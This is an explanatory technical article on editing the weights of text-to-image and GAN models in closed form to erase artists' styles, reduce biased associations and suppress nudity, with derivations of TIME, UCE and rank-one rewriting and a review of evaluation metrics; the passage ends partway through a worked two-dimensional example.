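# Editing the weights of diffusion models to remove artists' styles, biased associations and unwanted content

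## What is edited when an image generator is edited?

Model editing changes how a trained neural network behaves by altering a small, chosen part of its weights, the numbers set during training. In a text-to-image model, which generates a picture from a written description called a prompt, an edit changes the pictures that a phrase produces. For example, an edit can make a prompt naming a painter produce a painting in no particular style, or make "doctor" produce pictures of women more often. Many of these edits are closed-form, meaning that a formula gives the new weights directly and within seconds, whereas fine-tuning continues the model's training in many small steps.

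### From noise to picture

The first papers on such edits worked with Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators whose code and weights are public. Its design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). Researchers still use early versions of Stable Diffusion for testing. For example, *Erased but Recoverable* (November 2026) reports results on versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0.

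A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program adds random noise of varying strength to pictures, and the network learns to predict that noise by minimizing the squared difference between its prediction and the noise added. Generation starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, and the program subtracts a little of that prediction, repeating both steps, commonly about 50 times, until a picture remains. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so the same prompt gives different pictures with different seeds. Rombach and colleagues reduced the computation needed for training and generation by working on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, which a separate decoder expands into pixels at the end.

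The words come in through a text encoder. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, its text embedding. The embedding of a word depends on its neighbours, so "roses" in "a pack of blue roses" already carries some of the blueness. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and another with an empty prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

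prediction used = empty + α (prompted − empty), with α greater than 1.

Classifier-free guidance keeps the picture close to the text. It also gives the model a well-defined output when there is no prompt, and some edits use that output as a target.

### Keys and values

The embeddings steer the picture through cross-attention layers, of which Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16. Each of these layers holds two matrices that act on text alone. For a token with embedding c they compute

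k = W_k c and v = W_v c,

where k is the token's key and v its value. Meanwhile the layer computes a query for every position in the unfinished picture, a vector that describes what is taking shape there. It multiplies each query with each key, and the softmax function turns the products into positive weights that sum to one. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and m standing for the length of a key, the weights are M = softmax(QKᵀ/√m) and the output is MV, a weighted average of the values.

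Suppose a prompt mentions a bear and a bird, and at one position in the image the attention weights are 0.8 for "bear" and 0.2 for "bird". The layer then passes 0.8 times the value of "bear" plus 0.2 times the value of "bird" to the following layers. Roughly, then, W_k determines where in the image a word has an effect, and W_v determines what the word adds there.

An experiment by Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, supports this division but also shows its limits. They generated a picture of a lemon cake with Google's Imagen model and stored the attention weights. They then changed the prompt to a different kind of cake and reused the stored weights, taking only the values from the new prompt. The new picture showed a different cake in the same composition. Without the stored weights, the same seed gave a picture with an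 unrelated structure. But when they reused the weights from a bicycle picture at every step, a prompt for a car produced a bicycle, so the weights carry some of the content too. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, a paper from 2026, treats attention weights as a useful signal of where each word acts in the image, but not as exact outlines of objects.

A token's key and value do not depend on the step, the seed or anything already drawn. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) therefore chose to edit the matrices W_k and W_v in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Their method, TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing), was the first to edit these matrices in closed form. The matrices make up 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.4. However, the same two matrices in a layer process every word in the vocabulary, so a change made for "roses" can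 also change how "poppies" are drawn.

### Editing a picture and editing a model

The technique of Hertz and colleagues edits one image without changing the model's weights, so the next user starts from the same model as before. TIME instead takes a pair of prompts, such as "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses", and changes the weights so that the first behaves like the second. Afterwards, "a field of roses" and "a vase of roses" also produce blue flowers for every user and every seed, while a poppy field stays red.

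Judging a model edit therefore requires prompts other than the one that defined it. In Orgad and colleagues' test set, one edit turns "a dog" into "a green dog". Prompts for a puppy or a chihuahua should then produce green animals, but prompts for a cat or a wolf should not. These goals conflict because a stronger edit affects more of the related prompts and also more of the unrelated ones.

### Erasure, debiasing and moderation

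In this literature, a concept is anything that a phrase can name and the model can draw, such as a style, an object, a person or nudity. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes three kinds of edit to a concept. Its method, UCE, uses one formula for all three and varies only the target, which is the keys and values that the concept's embedding should produce after the edit.

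- **Erasure** stops the model from drawing a concept when a prompt names it. To erase the style of the artist Kelly McKernan, the edit gives the name the keys and values that the old matrices produced for "art". The replacement, here "art", is the anchor concept.
- **Debiasing** shifts how often an attribute appears with a concept that does not specify it. The edit keeps "doctor" as a doctor but adds measured amounts of attributes such as "male" and "female", until the generated doctors show the desired proportions.
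- **Moderation** maps a sensitive concept to the output for an empty prompt. After such an edit "nudity" steers the picture about as much as saying nothing would.

Usage varies. Many papers call the removal of nudity erasure as well, whatever the target.

### Three complaints, and why a filter does not answer them

Artists first objected to being imitated. Users of Stable Diffusion had found that they could often mimic a working artist just by prompting with "art in the style of" and the artist's name. On the project page for *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2024) report that such models can mimic the styles of more than 1,500 artists. In January 2023, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan, Karla Ortiz and others sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in a federal court in California. McKernan's style has since become a standard test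 case. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) set out to remove it and four other artists' styles with ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), a fine-tuning method. The model had learned the artists' styles, but the researchers saw no direct copies of particular works.

A second complaint is that image generators reproduce stereotypes. Orgad and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with "A photo of a CEO" and found female figures in only 4% of the images; the UCE paper reports 6%. The prompt doesn't specify gender, so the model relies on correlations from its training data. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) generated 100 images for each of 50 countries from prompts of the form "japanese body". Over 75% of the images for Japan contained explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35%. The training data is a likely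 cause, since 90% of the 100 training images closest to that phrase were explicit.

That finding applies equally to the third complaint, about sexual and violent images. Some users deliberately make such images of real people, while others get them without asking. The UCE project page lists nonconsensual deepfake pornography among the risks.

Stable Diffusion came with a "safety checker" that examines each finished picture and returns a black one if it detects something explicit. Such a filter has some effect on a company's own server, where users see only the pictures that pass it. When the code and weights are public, users can run the program themselves and switch the checker off. The UCE paper cites an August 2022 tutorial on removing it in five seconds. Schramowski and colleagues tested the image-sharing site Lexica with examples that they knew the checker would withhold, and the site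 generated the images anyway. Their own method pushes each denoising step away from a list of unwanted concepts, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone running the model can omit the push. Filters on single images also cannot deal with stereotypes, because one picture of a male CEO is unobjectionable and the bias shows only across many pictures.

An edit to the weights leaves no separate component to delete, but anyone who has the weights can train them further. *Erased but Recoverable* reports that the erasure method Co-Erasing lost much of its effect after common kinds of fine-tuning. The ESD paper's conclusion that users cannot circumvent such an erasure even with access to the weights is therefore too strong.

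### How researchers measure an edit

**Classification accuracy.** The most direct test is to generate images of the erased concept and run them through a classifier, a network that names what a picture shows. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) defines the "erasure success rate" as the share of those images in which the classifier still finds the concept, so despite the name, a lower rate is better. Accuracy on other concepts should stay high. Both results should be compared with the unedited model's. In the UCE paper's test, with 500 images per object, a classifier recognised 99.6% of the original model's French horns but only 15.6% of its cassette players, so a fall to zero shows a much larger change for the horn.

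Orgad and colleagues use three scores, each the share of images that a classifier assigns to the desired description. Efficacy is measured on the edited prompt, generality on related prompts, and specificity on prompts that should not change. For debiasing, Gandikota and colleagues compute the deviation Δ = |desired share − actual share| / desired share. With a target of 50% women, a model that draws women in 6% of its images scores 0.88, and a balanced one scores 0.

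The **CLIP score** measures how well a picture matches its prompt, with higher scores meaning a better match. CLIP is a pair of networks, trained on 400 million captioned images, that turn pictures and texts into comparable vectors. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, sets negative values to zero and multiplies by 2.5. Papers on editing usually report figures near 31 for unedited Stable Diffusion, which fits a cosine of 0.31 multiplied by 100. The score can miss details. Hessel and colleagues tested it on caption pairs from FOIL, a dataset in which other researchers had swapped one noun phrase in a correct caption for a wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The correct caption scored higher 87% of the time.

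**FID.** The Fréchet Inception Distance, from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, compares two sets of images. A recognition network turns every image into a vector of features, and each set then has a mean m and a covariance matrix C, which records how the features vary together. The distance is

d² = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower means more alike. The usual comparison is between generated images and real photographs from COCO, a large collection of captioned everyday scenes. FID ignores the prompts, so a model could draw the wrong things convincingly and still score well. Nor do values carry over between papers: unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 12.67 in the TIME paper and 14.49 in the UCE paper.

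Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (**LPIPS**) estimates how different two pictures look to a person. According to *AEROBLADE* (2024), the program passes both pictures through a recognition network, compares the network's internal activations at several layers, averages each layer's differences over the picture and adds up the results. Zhang, Isola and colleagues calibrated the measure on a collection of 484,000 human judgments in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). Tests of erasure compare pictures that the original and edited models generate from the same prompt and seed. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) treats a high value as good for the erased artist and a low value as good for all other artists. But a high value is weak evidence that a style was erased, because the picture could change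 while keeping the brushwork, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately used small patches to capture low-level similarity. In the ESD paper, people also rated images against an artist's real work.

**Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P)** is a set of 4,703 prompts compiled by Schramowski and colleagues. They collected up to 250 real users' prompts from Lexica for each of 26 keywords covering hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Only 1.5% of the prompts have toxic wording, so blocking offensive words would catch few of them. Yet when they generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, two classifiers marked 39% of the images as inappropriate. Some of these were errors, because one of the classifiers, Q16, also flags harmless images. Schramowski and colleagues put the false positives at roughly 9%.

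Papers on editing mostly use I2P to test for nudity, with NudeNet, a classifier that detects exposed body parts. The papers differ in what they count. For the same unedited model, the ESD paper reports 796 images with exposed body parts, while *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* lists 204 instances of female and 56 of male nudity. Raw counts from different papers are therefore not comparable, though a reduction measured within one paper is still informative.

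## How can changing one weight matrix change a single rule?

Closed-form edits to text-to-image models, including TIME and UCE, build on an idea from an earlier kind of image generator. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) treats a weight matrix as a memory that holds many rules, and shows how to overwrite one while disturbing the rest as little as possible.

They edited generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN is trained as a pair of networks. The generator makes pictures from random numbers, and the discriminator learns to tell those pictures from real photographs. Each improves in response to the other, and after training only the generator is needed. A generator trained on photographs of churches makes a new church from each new set of random numbers. It takes no prompt, so users could not name the rule they wanted to change and had to point to it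 in pictures.

### A matrix as a memory

Multiplying a vector k by a matrix W gives another vector, v = Wk. *Correlation Matrix Memories* (Kohonen, 1972) and *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory* (Anderson, 1972) independently used this operation to model memory. In this model, k is a key, v is the value stored under it, and multiplying k by W retrieves that value. All the stored pairs share the same matrix entries.

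In cross-attention, the "key" and "value" are both outputs, whereas a memory takes a key as input and returns a value. When someone edits cross-attention, W_k and W_v are treated as two separate memories. The text embedding c is the key for both, and W_k c and W_v c are the values they return.

In a GAN, the matrix belongs to a convolutional layer. Bau and colleagues describe a layer that takes 512 numbers at each location and outputs 256 numbers for each position in the surrounding 3 × 3 patch, so its weights form a matrix with 2,304 rows and 512 columns. The 512 numbers at one location are the key, and the value is the output pattern, which later layers turn into shapes. Similar places in different pictures, such as the tops of towers, have similar keys, so changing the value for one tower top can change towers in every picture.

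The simplest way to fill such a memory is to add up one matrix per pair:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

If all the keys have length one and are perpendicular to each other, looking up k₁ returns exactly v₁, because the dot product of k₁ with every other key is zero. But 512 dimensions have room for only 512 perpendicular keys. When keys aren't perpendicular, the lookup returns v₁ plus a portion of the other values, which Kohonen called crosstalk.

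Choosing W to minimize the total squared error, Σ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖², makes better use of the space. If K is the matrix with the keys as its columns and V the matrix with the values, the best choice W₀ satisfies

W₀KKᵀ = VKᵀ.

Bau and colleagues' hypothesis is that training leaves each layer of a generator in roughly this state.

### Overwriting one entry

Suppose that the key k* should return a new value v*. The new matrix W₁ then has to solve a constrained least-squares problem:

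minimize ‖V − WK‖² subject to Wk* = v*.

The constraint stores the new pair exactly, and the minimization keeps the errors on the old pairs small. The standard method for such problems introduces an unknown vector Λ, with one entry for each row of the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

W₁KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ.

By the equation for W₀, the term VKᵀ equals W₀KKᵀ. Writing C for KKᵀ and moving W₀ to the left gives (W₁ − W₀)C = Λk*ᵀ, and therefore

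W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.

The matrix C summarizes which directions the stored keys point in, and how strongly. Nobody has a list of the pairs that a network learned in training, but the edit can be computed without one because the formula uses C and does not include the old values V. Running the generator many times and collecting the keys gives an estimate of C, which can be reused for every later edit to that layer.

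The vector d = C⁻¹k* is the direction of the update, and it depends on the key but not on the new value. Λ determines how far each row of the matrix moves in that direction. Substituting W₁ into the constraint gives

Λ = (v* − W₀k*) / (dᵀk*),

which is the gap between the new value and the old output, divided by a single number.

Every row of the change Λdᵀ is a multiple of d, so the change has rank one. For the layer with 512 inputs, such an edit has 2,304 free numbers instead of about 1.18 million. The output for any other key k moves by Λ(dᵀk). Keys perpendicular to d therefore keep their old outputs, while a key with the same dᵀk as k* receives the full change. An edit defined on one tower can therefore affect other towers, as well as things that aren't towers.

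The formula depends less on the hypothesis about training than the derivation suggests. Minimizing the change in the outputs for the stored keys, ‖(W − W₀)K‖², under the same constraint gives the same W₁, whether or not W₀ was optimal. The hypothesis matters more for another claim on Bau and colleagues' project page, that one rule corresponds to one "line of memory" that a user can rewrite freely. Only experiments can show whether a direction in the matrix matches a rule that a person would recognize.

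### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a memory stores the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1), and W₀ is the identity matrix, so each key returns itself. The edit should make the key (1, 0) return (0, 1) instead.

The matrix C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The update direction is therefore d = C⁻¹k* = (1, −1). Since dᵀk* is 1, Λ is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The change Λdᵀ has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and adding it to the identity gives W₁, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

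This matrix swaps the two coordinates. It sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as required, and still maps (1, 1) to itself because d is perpendicular to (1, 1). An update along k* alone, W₀ + Λk*ᵀ, would also send (1, 0) to (0, 1). But it would send (1, 1) to (0, 2), because (1, 1) has a dot product of 1 with (1, 0) and so receives the full change.

*Variational Linear Attention* (2026) uses the same weighting by an inverse matrix in a memory for language models. With 24 key-value pairs stored in a 32-dimensional memory, this design returned every value correctly, while DeltaNet, which makes each change along the new key itself, returned 1% correctly.

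When a memory holds more keys than it has dimensions, changing the value for one key usually has to disturb the values for others. Suppose the two-dimensional memory also stores (0, 1), which returns itself. Because (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), its output must be the sum of their outputs, so no matrix can store the new pair and leave both (1, 1) and (0, 1) unchanged. The formula spreads the error across both keys, sending (1, 1) to (½, 1½) and (0, 1) to (½, ½). The squared errors on these two keys add up to 1, compared with 2 for either the swap or the update along k*. A layer in a real generator also has more keys than dimensions, since it has 512 dimensions and receives a key from every location in every picture.

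### From the formula to a working edit

Bau and colleagues built an interface for editing a generator by copying and pasting. To put hats on horses, the user copied a helmet from a rider's head, pasted it onto one horse and marked the heads of a few other horses. The copied features supplied the new value, and the marked heads determined the update direction. The edited model drew hats on horses in many poses, although its training photographs showed no horses with hats. One edit took about eight seconds on a single graphics processor.

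A GAN layer applies normalization and other nonlinear steps besides multiplying by a matrix, so the closed-form formula for Λ no longer gives the desired output. For these edits, Bau and colleagues kept the direction C⁻¹k* and found the size of the change by a short optimization. An appendix to *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* says the main tests used 2,001 gradient steps and returned the change to the permitted directions every ten steps. A pasted object may need several directions because it can cover many locations, each with its own key. Replacing domes with trees took a rank-one change, while replacing them with spires took a rank-ten change.

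The memory view also works better in some layers than in others. It assumes that a key produces much the same patch whatever surrounds it. Bau and colleagues checked this by rendering patches in isolation and using FID to compare them with patches cut from complete pictures. In StyleGAN v2, the GAN they used in most of their tests, layers 6 to 11 were the most suitable.

### Removing watermarks

The church generator sometimes produced images overlaid with text that resembled the watermarks on stock photographs in its training data. Bau and colleagues counted the visible watermarks in 1,000 generated images. An earlier technique, GAN Dissection, finds the units (individual feature channels) most closely correlated with an object and sets them to zero.

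| Model | Watermarks in the middle | Watermarks at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units set to zero | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units set to zero | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one edit | 0 | 0 |

Switching off 60 units also began to alter the churches themselves, whereas the rank-one edit changed little else. For that edit, the user had marked the text in ten images, and the target was one image from which switching off 30 units had removed the watermark. The edit thus removed watermarks that switching off 30 units had missed. Finding none in 1,000 images is still compatible with a rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, so some watermarks may remain.

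Other removals were less complete. An edit to a face generator removed most glasses but left the side pieces of some frames and the distortion that lenses cause around the eyes. These traces suggest that the model drew parts of the glasses by rules that the edit did not change. Another edit removed trees in front of buildings, but the model could still draw trees beside them, so an edit's effect can depend on where an object appears.

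### Domes, smiles and fine-tuning

Bau and colleagues compared the method with others on two edits, replacing church domes with spires and giving faces open-mouthed smiles, and generated 10,000 images for each test. They measured changes to the rest of the picture with LPIPS, where lower values mean less change. In the table, the "free single-layer edit" can change one layer's weights in any direction, and "pixel copying" uses an alignment program, Neural Best-Buddies, to transfer the pasted object to each finished picture.

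| Method | Dome pixels changed | Change outside domes | Smiling faces | Change outside mouths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank edit | 92.0% | 0.02 | 84.4% | 0.04 |
| Free single-layer edit | 80.7% | 0.29 | 90.9% | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 41.2% | 0.36 | 85.8% | 0.40 |
| Pixel copying | 70.0% | 0.08 | 94.8% | 0.32 |
| Unedited model | – | – | 78.4% | – |

On domes, the low-rank edit did best on both measures. The most informative comparison is with the free single-layer edit, which changes the same layer. Restricting the edit's direction reduced the change outside the domes from 0.29 to 0.02 and made the replacement more successful. The free edit probably overfits, because with over a million weights to adjust, it can reproduce a single example without learning anything that carries over to other churches.

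The fine-tuning result needs more caution. The formula that Bau and colleagues cite for this baseline measures only how well the output matches the example, with no penalty for changing other pictures. If they ran it in that form, part of the baseline's high score for unwanted change comes from the missing penalty, and the test is weak evidence about fine-tuning methods that include one. The measure of success is also loose, because it counts the dome pixels that a recognition network classified as part of a building after the edit, without checking for a spire.

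Every alternative in the table produced more smiling faces than the low-rank edit. The unedited model drew 21.6% of faces without a smile. The low-rank edit reduced that share to 15.6%, and pixel copying reduced it to 5.2%. However, the alternatives changed far more of the face outside the mouth, and human raters rarely preferred the results. When raters compared the same face edited by two methods, they judged the fine-tuned version more realistic than the low-rank one only 8.7% of the time, and the pixel-copied version more realistic than the low-rank one only 9.8% of the time.

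Replacing domes with trees was harder. The low-rank edit changed 48.7% of dome pixels, while fine-tuning changed 10.2%. A variant of the edit that directly optimized Λ changed 59.4%, but it also changed more elsewhere (0.13 against 0.03).

### Reversing a rule about light

The edits to domes and smiles replace one shape with another. Bau and colleagues also changed a relationship between distant parts of a picture. A GAN trained on photographs of kitchens had learned to draw reflections along with windows. When the researchers switched on the units that draw windows, bright patches also appeared on shiny tabletops.

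They generated 15 scenes, each once with windows and once without, and marked the tabletop areas where the reflected light differed. They then optimized for a rank-one change that would make tabletops dark in the scenes with windows and bright in the scenes without. They tried this on each layer separately and kept the most successful result, which was in layer 6. In the edited model, adding windows made the reflections dimmer, and removing windows made them brighter.

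A rank-one change to one layer was therefore enough to invert a rule that links separate objects. The experiment does not test the formula C⁻¹k*, because the optimization found both the direction and the size of the change. The evidence is also weaker than for the watermarks, since Bau and colleagues show sample pictures of the reversal but give no success rate.

*Rewriting the rules of machine-generated art* (MIT News, 2020) reported that some rules appeared to be "edit-proof" and that some of the researchers' attempts had failed. The formula guarantees a new output for one key in one matrix, but later layers still determine how that output appears in the finished picture.

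### From pictures to facts

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) applied the rank-one formula to language models. Its method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes a single fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, by using the subject as the key and an optimized vector for the new fact as the value. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which replaces the exact constraint with a least-squares penalty over many new pairs, as TIME and UCE later did for image generators, and spreads the change over several layers. This allowed MEMIT to store 10,000 facts at once, whereas ROME's results began to worsen at about 32 successive edits.

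## How does a formula redirect a phrase in a text-to-image model?

TIME and UCE both turn a request such as "draw this phrase like that one" into a least-squares problem for the matrices W_k and W_v. Kim and Qi reduce this family of edits to a single term,

‖Wc − W_old c*‖²,

where W_old is the original matrix, W is the new one, c is the embedding of the phrase that the edit changes, and c* is the embedding of the phrase whose output it should produce.

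Infinitely many matrices W reduce this term to zero, including some that would garble all other words. A text embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers, and the term constrains W only along the direction of c. TIME and UCE add different expressions to the term to pick one of these matrices.

### TIME: matching two prompts

Orgad and colleagues start from a source prompt, "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, "a pack of blue roses". TIME pairs the embedding of each source token with that of the same token in the destination prompt, such as "roses" with "roses". It discards the embedding of "blue", which has no match in the source prompt, but the destination's embedding of "roses" still carries the colour into the edit.

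The text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 works from left to right, so a token's embedding depends only on that token and the ones before it. "A", "pack" and "of" therefore have identical embeddings in both prompts, and the edit aims to change nothing for these tokens. The embeddings differ from "roses" onwards, including those of the padding tokens that fill every prompt up to 77 tokens. TIME edits the padding as well as the matching words, according to *ReFACT* (2023), which describes a related method for editing the text encoder. For replacements between objects that share no word, such as "avocado" for "apple", the tests in *ReFACT* applied TIME only to the padding.

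The old matrices supply the targets. For each pair of tokens, TIME computes the destination's key k* = W_k c* and its value v* = W_v c*. It then looks for the value matrix W that minimizes

Σᵢ ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + λ‖W − W_old‖²,

and solves the same problem for the key matrix with k* in place of v*. The last norm is the sum of the squared changes to all entries of the matrix, and λ is a positive number that the user chooses. The sum pulls the source prompt's output towards the destination's output, while the penalty discourages any change at all.

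Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution:

W = (λW_old + Σᵢ vᵢ*cᵢᵀ)(λI + Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists. For any nonzero vector x, multiplying the second bracket by x on both sides gives λ‖x‖² + Σᵢ(cᵢ·x)², which is positive, so the bracket cannot send x to zero. In practice, Orgad and colleagues found that the computation became numerically unstable for λ below 0.01.

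No layer's solution depends on another layer's, so the program solves 32 separate problems, one for the keys and one for the values in each of the 16 cross-attention layers.

### What the uniform penalty can and cannot do

With a single token, the solution simplifies to

W = W_old + (v* − W_old c)cᵀ / (λ + ‖c‖²).

This is a rank-one update like the one for GANs, but its direction is c itself. It changes the output for any embedding q by the gap v* − W_old c, multiplied by (c·q)/(λ + ‖c‖²). When q = c, this fraction is below one, so the output moves only part of the way to the target.

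The same fraction explains why the edit carries over to "a field of roses". The embedding of "roses" in that prompt differs a little from the one in "a pack of roses", but the two have a large dot product. "Poppies" also has some overlap with "roses", so the edit affects it too. Raising λ shrinks both effects by the same factor, so in this simple case no value of λ can change the roses without also changing the poppies.

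Real edits involve many tokens but follow a similar pattern. When Orgad and colleagues raised λ from 0.1 to 1,000 on a validation set of eight edits, generality (measured on related prompts) fell from 67.8% to 57.0%, while specificity (measured on prompts that should not change) rose only from 65.4% to 68.0%. At λ = 100,000, specificity reached 74.5%, but generality dropped to 33.1%.

These large values of λ are less extreme than they look, because λ's effect depends on its size relative to the squared lengths of the embeddings, summed over many tokens. Orgad and colleagues used λ to control the strength of gender edits, choosing values from 0.01 for "housekeeper" to 1,000,000 for "clerk".

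They also added three more versions of each prompt to every edit, beginning with "A photo of", "An image of" and "A picture of". At λ = 0.1, this raised generality on the validation set from 60.2% to 67.8% but lowered specificity from 67.8% to 65.4%.

The main test covered 104 edits, each applied to a fresh copy of the model:

| | Unedited model | After TIME |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy (the edited prompt) | 10.5% | 88.1% |
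| Generality (related prompts) | 12.3% | 69.0% |
| Specificity (neighbouring prompts) | 90.1% | 68.3% |

The edits clearly work, but they also worsen the results for neighbouring prompts. The usual measures of overall quality don't show this, probably because few COCO captions mention anything close to an edited phrase. FID on those captions improved slightly, from 12.67 to 12.10, and the CLIP score fell only from 31.24 to 30.88.

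The selection of the 104 edits also favours TIME. Orgad and colleagues began with 147 and dropped 43 because the unedited model could not reliably draw the destination even when the prompt described it in full. Among their test cases, the model's success with the full description had a correlation of 0.73 with TIME's success. The formula can only redirect a phrase to an output that the old matrices already produce, so it cannot enable the model to draw something new.

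TIME can make several edits at once by adding up their terms. Orgad and colleagues combined 82 edits this way with λ = 1,000. Efficacy was 89% and generality 75%, but specificity fell to 47%.

### Why edit both keys and values?

An edit that changed only W_v would make the phrase add the target's content to the picture, but the phrase would still attract attention in the same places. Changing W_k as well makes the phrase attract attention where the target phrase would. Because the attention weights sum to one, changing one word's key also changes how much the other words contribute.

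Orgad and colleagues compared the two options on their eight validation edits. With λ = 0.1, editing both matrices gave 67.8% generality and 65.4% specificity, while editing only the values gave 59.8% and 69.4%. They chose to edit both because this gave the higher harmonic mean (66.6% against 64.2%), an average that falls when the two scores are far apart. The difference was small, and eight edits are not much evidence. UCE also edits both matrices, but *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later closed-form method, edits only the values.

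### UCE: naming what should stay the same

Gandikota and colleagues attribute TIME's side effects to its penalty, which treats all directions alike. An edit that makes more doctors female, for example, may do the same to teachers, and nothing in TIME's objective refers to teachers. UCE lets the user name them. The edit set E contains the concepts to change, each with a target output v*, and the preservation set P contains concepts whose outputs should stay the same. UCE minimizes

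Σ_E ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖Wcⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²,

where the first sum runs over E and the second over P. To find the minimum, differentiate with respect to W and set the result to zero:

2Σ_E (Wcᵢ − vᵢ*)cᵢᵀ + 2Σ_P (Wcⱼ − W_old cⱼ)cⱼᵀ = 0.

Dividing by two and collecting the terms that contain W on the left gives

W(Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ) = Σ_E vᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W_old cⱼcⱼᵀ.

Writing C for the bracket on the left and multiplying both sides by its inverse gives UCE's solution:

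W = (Σ_E vᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W_old cⱼcⱼᵀ)C⁻¹.

Subtracting W_old from both sides shows what the edit changes:

W − W_old = Σ_E (vᵢ* − W_old cᵢ)cᵢᵀC⁻¹.

Each edited concept adds a term to the weight update: the difference between its target output and its old output, multiplied by a direction. The preserved concepts appear only in C, which turns that direction away from them. Gandikota and colleagues show in an appendix that MEMIT's update for language models has the same form.

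With one edited concept, the direction is C⁻¹c, as in the rewriting of GANs, but UCE computes C from a list that someone wrote rather than from a large sample of keys that the generator produced. Like MEMIT, UCE also drops the strict constraint on the new output, so the other terms can prevent the edit from fully achieving it.

TIME's way of pairing tokens does not work for most erasures because the two phrases share no words, as with "Kelly McKernan" and "art". For phrases of several tokens, UCE aligns the last token of the edited phrase with the last token of the target phrase. This is sensible because the encoder processes text from left to right. The embedding of "Kelly" is the same whichever surname follows, so only the last token's embedding can reflect the whole name.

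### One formula, three targets

The solution holds for any target v*, so erasure, debiasing and moderation differ only in the choice of v*.

For erasure, the target is the old output for an anchor concept with embedding c_a:

v* = W_old c_a.

The anchor is usually a broader category, so that the picture still fits the rest of the prompt. Li and colleagues give the example of redirecting "Snoopy" to "dog".

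For debiasing, the target keeps the concept and adds attributes to it:

v* = W_old(c + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + … + α_p a_p).

Here a₁ to a_p are the embeddings of words such as "male" and "female", and the numbers α₁ to α_p are their strengths, which UCE finds by repeatedly generating test images. The target is a fixed vector, so it moves "doctor" by the same amount in every prompt. The random starting noise then determines whether a particular picture shows a man or a woman. TIME can debias too, but it uses a single destination, such as "a female CEO", and a λ large enough to stop the edit partway. UCE's sum can include any number of attributes, so Gandikota and colleagues were able to apply it to several racial categories at once.

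For moderation, the target is the old output for the empty prompt, whose embedding is c₀:

v* = W_old c₀.

*Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports tests in which the prompt "nudity" produced only landscapes or other unrelated pictures after an edit of this kind. Moderation is mathematically the same as erasure with the empty prompt as the anchor. Gandikota and colleagues don't clearly separate the two on the UCE project page, where they describe steering artists' names towards either "art" or an empty prompt.

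All three targets have the form W_old c*, where c* is some combination of embeddings. The old matrix therefore factors out of the solution:

W = W_old R, with R = (Σ_E cᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ)C⁻¹.

R depends only on text embeddings, so it is the same for keys and values in every layer. Editing all 32 matrices therefore has exactly the same effect as multiplying each token's embedding by R before it enters the original cross-attention layers. TIME's solution can be factored the same way.

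### A worked example

A two-dimensional example shows how the methods differ. Let W_old be the identity matrix, which maps every embedding to itself, so the new matrix W equals R. The concept to erase is c = (1, 0), and its anchor is (0, 1). A neighbouring concept, p = (0.6, 0.8), should stay unchanged.

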